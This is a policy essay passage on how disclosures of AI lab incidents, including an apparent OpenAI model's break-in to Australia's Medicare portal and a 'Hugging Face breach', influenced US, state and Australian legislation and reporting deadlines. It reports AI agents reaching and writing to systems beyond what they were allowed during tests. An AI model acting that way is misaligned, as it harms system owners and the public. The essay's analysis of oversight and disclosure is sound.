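The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's description well, and people reacted quickly. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. California's attorney general opened the investigation that led to his November lawsuit. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records, with little success. By early September, according to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI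 and Anthropic each paused some of their riskier work. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits.

If OpenAI's role had stayed secret for fifteen months, as its 2023 break-in did, the public would have learned of it in October 2027. By then, the congressional elections and the deadline for passing any bill in the current Congress would have passed.

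### How much did the disclosure cause?

Much of the legislation predates the breach. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Two days later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were drafting. The bill became the FRONTIER Act, one of the main proposals on AI oversight. New York's governor signed the final version of her state's reporting law on 27 March, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

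Even the shutdown bill may have been influenced less by the breach than its date suggests. Few offices can write a detailed bill in two days, so the sponsors had probably been working on it already. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the department within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. If the breach had inspired the wording, the sponsors would presumably have made the bill cover it.

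The breach also competed with other news for the public's attention. Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted break-ins of their own, and the German wiki and the Medicare portal came to light in September. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and water rather than runaway agents, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) linked the growing urgency in Congress to a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and sales to China, unrelated to any lab incident.

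The same article describes a new group called Irreplaceable, which wants to halt frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement brought perhaps a million people to a march in New York in June 1982, fifteen months before Petrov's alarm and long before anyone outside the Soviet Union heard of it. People can demand policy change out of a general fear of a technology, without knowing about its worst incidents.

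The disclosures had a clearer effect on what the proposals contain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting, and that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that will help investigate AI malfunctions. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month after its admission. In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the breach that they did not regret opposing the bill.

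Australia offers the best evidence that learning of an incident can change policy. After the government heard about an incident involving its own website, it ordered a review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It promised a new regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly. The government was already working on national AI standards, so the incident probably made the plan stricter rather than creating it. The government has also kept the full review secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

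Little of this has become law. Eleven AI bills had passed a House committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December, AP still found no consensus on what a federal law should contain. California's plan needs a bill. Australia's has no draft text or start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies moved faster, but they could also reverse course faster, and OpenAI's first training pause lasted two weeks.

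The breach probably had its largest effect on other disclosures, because it led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their archives.

### The case for waiting

Early reports are often wrong, and people can act on the mistakes. Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island, officials in Washington misread a radiation measurement from a helicopter above the plant and thought a much worse release was under way. Pennsylvania's governor then advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and about 140,000 people left. A company's lawyers could reasonably cite that week when asking for more time.

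The first accounts of the Medicare break-in also conflicted. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported on 24 September that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia, in an email on 10 September, that the model created "a small test file" on the server. The email reached the press later. Publishing it, rather than investigating further, would have prevented the confusion.

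A premature announcement can also help attackers. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports a claim by Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, a company that publishes a flaw before the owner has repaired it lets criminals exploit it almost immediately. In October the Australian government had to take several websites offline and repair them urgently after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

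This is a strong reason to keep a flaw from the public for some days, and an even stronger reason to tell its owner at once. If attackers now need only hours to exploit a flaw, an owner who doesn't learn of it for 29 days is in serious danger.

### A short notice, then a full report

Most arguments for waiting concern the contents of a report, and a company can leave the uncertain parts out of a first notice. American reactor operators already phone the regulator first and send the analysis later. The EU's NIS2 directive has a similar rule for cyberattacks on important companies and public bodies. These organizations must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.

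OpenAI could have done the same in August. Its short email to Services Australia described the flaw, listed what the model had read and written, reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing. The finding about patients' records may have taken some time to establish, but the rest seems unlikely to have taken a month. OpenAI could have sent a note on 12 August saying it did not yet know whether the model had reached the records.

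A rule for quick notice needs to apply before a company is sure an incident occurred, and New York's may now do so. According to Infobae, the new state office that will enforce the law says the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe so. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies could still dispute what counts as reasonable grounds, but they can no longer put off the deadline just by continuing to investigate. The rule still applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not have covered the Medicare portal.

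Companies will also report sooner if a hasty first notice cannot be used against them in court. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, notes that the government's announcement did not mention limits on how officials may use what a company tells them. Without such limits, careful lawyers will keep advising clients to investigate before reporting.

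The authority receiving the notice also has to be ready for it. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, Australian time, to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but nobody there looked at the message until the daily inbox check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began to test the claim on Monday. While preparing to make the incident public, officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce it first.
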